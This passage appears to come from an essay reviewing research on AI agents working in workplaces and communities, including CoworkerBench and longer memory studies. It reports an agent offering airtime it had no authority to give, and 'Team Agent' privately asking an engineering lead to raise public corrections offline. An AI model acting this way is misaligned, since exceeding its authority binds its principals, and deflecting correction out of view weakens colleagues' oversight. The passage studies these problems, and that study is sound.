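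These agents started each run with no memory of earlier ones, so *CoworkerBench* can't show whether an agent that broke a promise on Monday would be more careful on Tuesday. Longer studies address other questions. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes an agent with a lasting memory that worked for 306 days, but with a single medical researcher rather than a community. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that talk aloud, reports a field experiment in which an AI system interviewed job applicants. More of them received offers and started work, but the experiment didn't test whether the system could correct what it remembered from one conversation to the next.

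Memory seems to make some difference. In *The relational reflexivity of frontier models*, Carrigan describes asking a new Claude model about its own behaviour. It answered by referring to their conversations over recent weeks. He thinks the latest models can reflect on a relationship in a "narrow and thin" way, which the previous generation could not. But explaining yourself to one user is much easier than answering to a group. If an agent offers airtime it had no right to offer, the station has to honour the offer or apologise.

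Team Agent was furthest from meeting the condition of correction by colleagues, partly because of how those colleagues treated it. One engineering lead did tell it in a team channel to stop talking, and it sent him a private message asking him to raise such things offline in future. But a participant in the study noticed that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague who needs help, whereas they expect an agent to be useful already. A human newcomer would probably tag the vice-president too if nobody had taught them how to behave.
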